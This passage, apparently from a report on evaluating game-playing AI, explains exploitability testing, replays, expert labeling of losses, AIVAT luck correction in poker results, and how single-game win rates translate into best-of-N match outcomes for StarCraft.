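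Testing the AI against a strong opponent that never adapts can miss weaknesses that an adaptive opponent would exploit. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic et al., 2026) distinguishes choices that lose value even against a perfect opponent from good choices that a player makes too often or too rarely. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always throws rock makes only the second kind of mistake, which loses nothing against an equilibrium opponent. A StarCraft AI that rushed far too often might likewise have a normal record against an opponent who mixed builds correctly, but a terrible one against an opponent who noticed the habit and adapted.

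**Replays from saved positions.** A researcher can also restart a game from a point before the AI lost and let it play on many times. This is easiest in Generals.io, where nothing is random once the map and starting places are drawn. Straka and colleagues ran 10,000 recorded games through their simulator, which reproduced every cell on every turn. In StarCraft, the researcher would have to restore the AI's memory as well as the position.

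Suppose an AI opened greedily and lost to a rush. If it opens greedily in 26 of 200 reruns, or 13%, it is mixing its builds in about the same proportions as the best player in the earlier model of safe play. If it does so in 190, it is predictable. Reruns from a later point can show whether the AI usually recovers after the rush arrives, but they need a stand-in for the human opponent, and the stand-in may play quite differently from the human. Reruns also show only how often the AI makes a choice, and nobody knows the right frequency for the real game.

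Strong players could watch every game the AI lost and label the cause as a wrong guess about builds, a tactical blunder, a failure to understand an unfamiliar strategy, or a technical fault. They should agree on the labels beforehand and work separately. They should also watch a sample of the AI's wins, because a risky build looks like a blunder to someone who sees only the games where it failed.

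The numbers would be small. If the judges blamed ten of AlphaStar's 29 ladder losses on wrong guesses about builds, those ten would be 11% of all 90 games, with a 95% interval from 5% to 19%. Some of them might still be avoidable, because an AI that chose its builds with better probabilities would guess wrong less often. The judges' labels are most useful for deciding which losses to rerun and which weaknesses to look for with an exploiter.

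### Removing luck from poker results

Poker researchers needed better methods early because the cards make results noisy. Their main test was heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, a two-player game in which each player gets two private cards, up to five shared cards appear during the betting, and a player can bet any amount up to all their chips. Researchers often measure results in big blinds per 100 hands. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Professionals consider 5 big blinds per 100 hands a good win rate.

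In 2015 the poker program Claudico played 80,000 hands against professionals and lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands. This is a huge margin, but *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) describes the result as only on the edge of statistical significance. Libratus later played 120,000 hands and won by 14.7 big blinds per 100. If the two sides had been equal, the probability of such a result would have been about 0.0002.

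AIVAT, which Burch and colleagues introduced, gets more information from each poker hand by subtracting an estimate of the luck. It can do this for the cards, whose probabilities are known, and for the AI's random choices, whose probabilities the program stores. It cannot correct directly for the human's choices, because nobody knows how likely each one was.

For example, in a made-up game, the AI is equally likely to get a strong card or a weak one. Before the match, the researchers estimate that the AI will win 4 chips on average with a strong card and lose 2 with a weak one, so its average result before the deal is a gain of 1 chip. With a weak card, the AI bluffs a quarter of the time. The researchers estimate that it loses 5 chips on average when it bluffs and 1 when it does not, which averages to the same loss of 2 chips.

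In one hand, the AI gets the weak card and bluffs. The human calls, and the AI loses 6 chips.

| | Estimate before | Estimate after | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI gets a weak card | +1 | −2 | −3 |
| The AI decides to bluff | −2 | −5 | −3 |

The adjusted result is the actual result minus the luck:

−6 − (−3) − (−3) = 0.

The AI lost 6 chips, but AIVAT records the hand as even.

These corrections average zero in the long run, so they favour neither side. A weak card counts as 3 chips of bad luck and a strong card as 3 chips of good luck, and each comes up half the time. A bluff counts as 3 chips of bad luck and happens a quarter of the time, while not bluffing counts as 1 chip of good luck and happens three quarters of the time. The corrections average zero even if the estimates are wrong, because each correction is the difference between an estimate and the average of the estimates for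 everything that could have happened. Bad estimates make AIVAT less precise but do not bias it.

The full AIVAT method also averages the result over all the hands the AI could have held, giving more weight to those with which it would have been more likely to make the same bets. This works because the human cannot see the AI's cards, and so would have acted the same way if the AI had made those bets with a different hand.

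In Texas hold'em, AIVAT reduced the standard deviation of the results by 68%. The number of hands needed is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so about a tenth as many hands give the same precision. In Leduc hold'em, a tiny poker game made for research, the reduction was 99.8% when the AI played a copy of itself and Burch and colleagues had nearly perfect estimates. The reduction was between 48% and 75% when one side just called or raised at random, because the estimates fitted that style less well.

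DeepStack's developers had better estimates for Texas hold'em, which cut the standard deviation by 85%, as much as playing about 44 times as many hands would. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) also notes that AIVAT works better when the estimates are better. In 44,852 hands against 33 professionals, DeepStack won 49.2 big blinds per 100 hands before the correction, just over 4 standard deviations above zero, and 48.6 after it, more than 20 standard deviations above zero.

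The correction can also reverse a result. Pluribus, a program for six-player poker, lost 7.0 big blinds per 100 hands over 10,000 hands, with a standard error of 8.8. AIVAT turned this into a win of 4.8, with a standard error of 2.5. Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, accept the corrected result but show that the method is easy to misuse. By choosing the estimates after seeing the hands, they could make any of the 14 players appear to have won or lost, with overwhelming statistical significance either way. Researchers therefore need to choose their estimates before the match.

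Kim and Sandholm also show how much AIVAT depends on knowing the AI's probabilities. They did not have those for Pluribus, so they could correct only for the cards. An older method of correcting for the cards reduced the standard error only from 8.8 to 8.5. One of their own versions increased it to 9.9 because its estimates were poor. Giving less weight to hands with uncertain estimates reduced it to 7.5.

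The GTO Wizard Benchmark uses AIVAT to test language models. Provost and colleagues had each model play 5,000 hands against a poker program that stays close to equilibrium. The best model in their March 2026 results lost 16 big blinds per 100 hands, with an uncertainty of 3. Without AIVAT, the uncertainty would have been about 9, so a loss of 16 would not have been clearly different from zero.

### What would carry over to StarCraft

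AIVAT could also work with wins and losses. If a human win counts as 1 and an AI win as 0, the average adjusted result is an unbiased estimate of the human win rate. The adjusted result of a single game could be below 0 or above 1, so the researchers would need an ordinary standard error instead of the Clopper-Pearson interval.

The method needs the AI's action probabilities and estimates of each side's chances during the game. Many game-playing programs already compute both. The Generals.io agent, for example, produces a probability for every move and a prediction of who will win. Its developers could probably apply part of AIVAT to the games it has already played.

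StarCraft would benefit less than poker because its rules involve little chance. Correcting for where players start might help a little on Brood War maps with four starting positions. Most of the gain would have to come from correcting for the AI's own random choices, especially its choice of build.

The three-build model gives a rough estimate of that gain. With the weaker counter-builds, where the human wins 11.7% of games, the AI's choice of build accounts for only about 4% of the variance in the results, so correcting for it perfectly would reduce the number of games needed by about 4%. With the stronger counter-builds, the reduction would be 28%. Both are far below the 90% reduction that AIVAT achieves in poker, because most of the variance comes from what happens after the players choose their builds.

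AIVAT could also correct for the AI's later choices, but a StarCraft AI makes thousands per game. Each correction would depend on an estimate of how a small change, such as moving one unit slightly further, affects the chance of winning. If those estimates are poor, the corrections could add more noise than they remove, as they did for Kim and Sandholm.

Averaging over the armies and buildings the AI might have had would be even harder. In poker, the AI's cards stay hidden until the end of the hand, but in StarCraft the human scouts, fights the AI's army and reacts to what it contains. The researchers could therefore average only over armies and buildings that would have looked exactly the same to the human all game, and there may be few of these.

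For now, the most reliable way to reduce the uncertainty in StarCraft is to play more games. That should become easier if developers let professionals play a frozen copy of an AI whenever they like, with every game recorded.

### From single games to matches

StarCraft tournaments usually decide a pairing by a match of several games, which hides most of the games a weaker player wins. To win a best-of-five match, a player has to win three games before losing three. If the human wins each game with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of winning the match is

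p³ × (1 + 3(1 − p) + 6(1 − p)²).

The three terms in brackets are for matches that the human wins 3–0, 3–1 and 3–2. With p = 11.7%, the result is 1.3%.

| Human wins each game | Best of three | Best of five | Best of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| 11.7% | 3.8% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| 25% | 15.6% | 10.4% | 7.1% |

An AI could therefore lose one game in nine to the best humans and still look almost unbeatable in tournaments. Match results are a poor way to estimate the win rate for single games. If an AI won 30 best-of-five matches in a row, the rule of three would exclude only human match win rates above about 10%, and a human who won a quarter of all games would win about that share of matches. Organisers should report the score of every match as well as its winner.

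The table probably understates the humans' chances, because games in a match are not fully independent. Suppose that half of the professionals win 1% of their games against the AI and the other half win 22.4%, perhaps because their style works well against it. Together they still win 11.7% of games, but they win 3.9% of best-of-five matches, three times the figure in the table.
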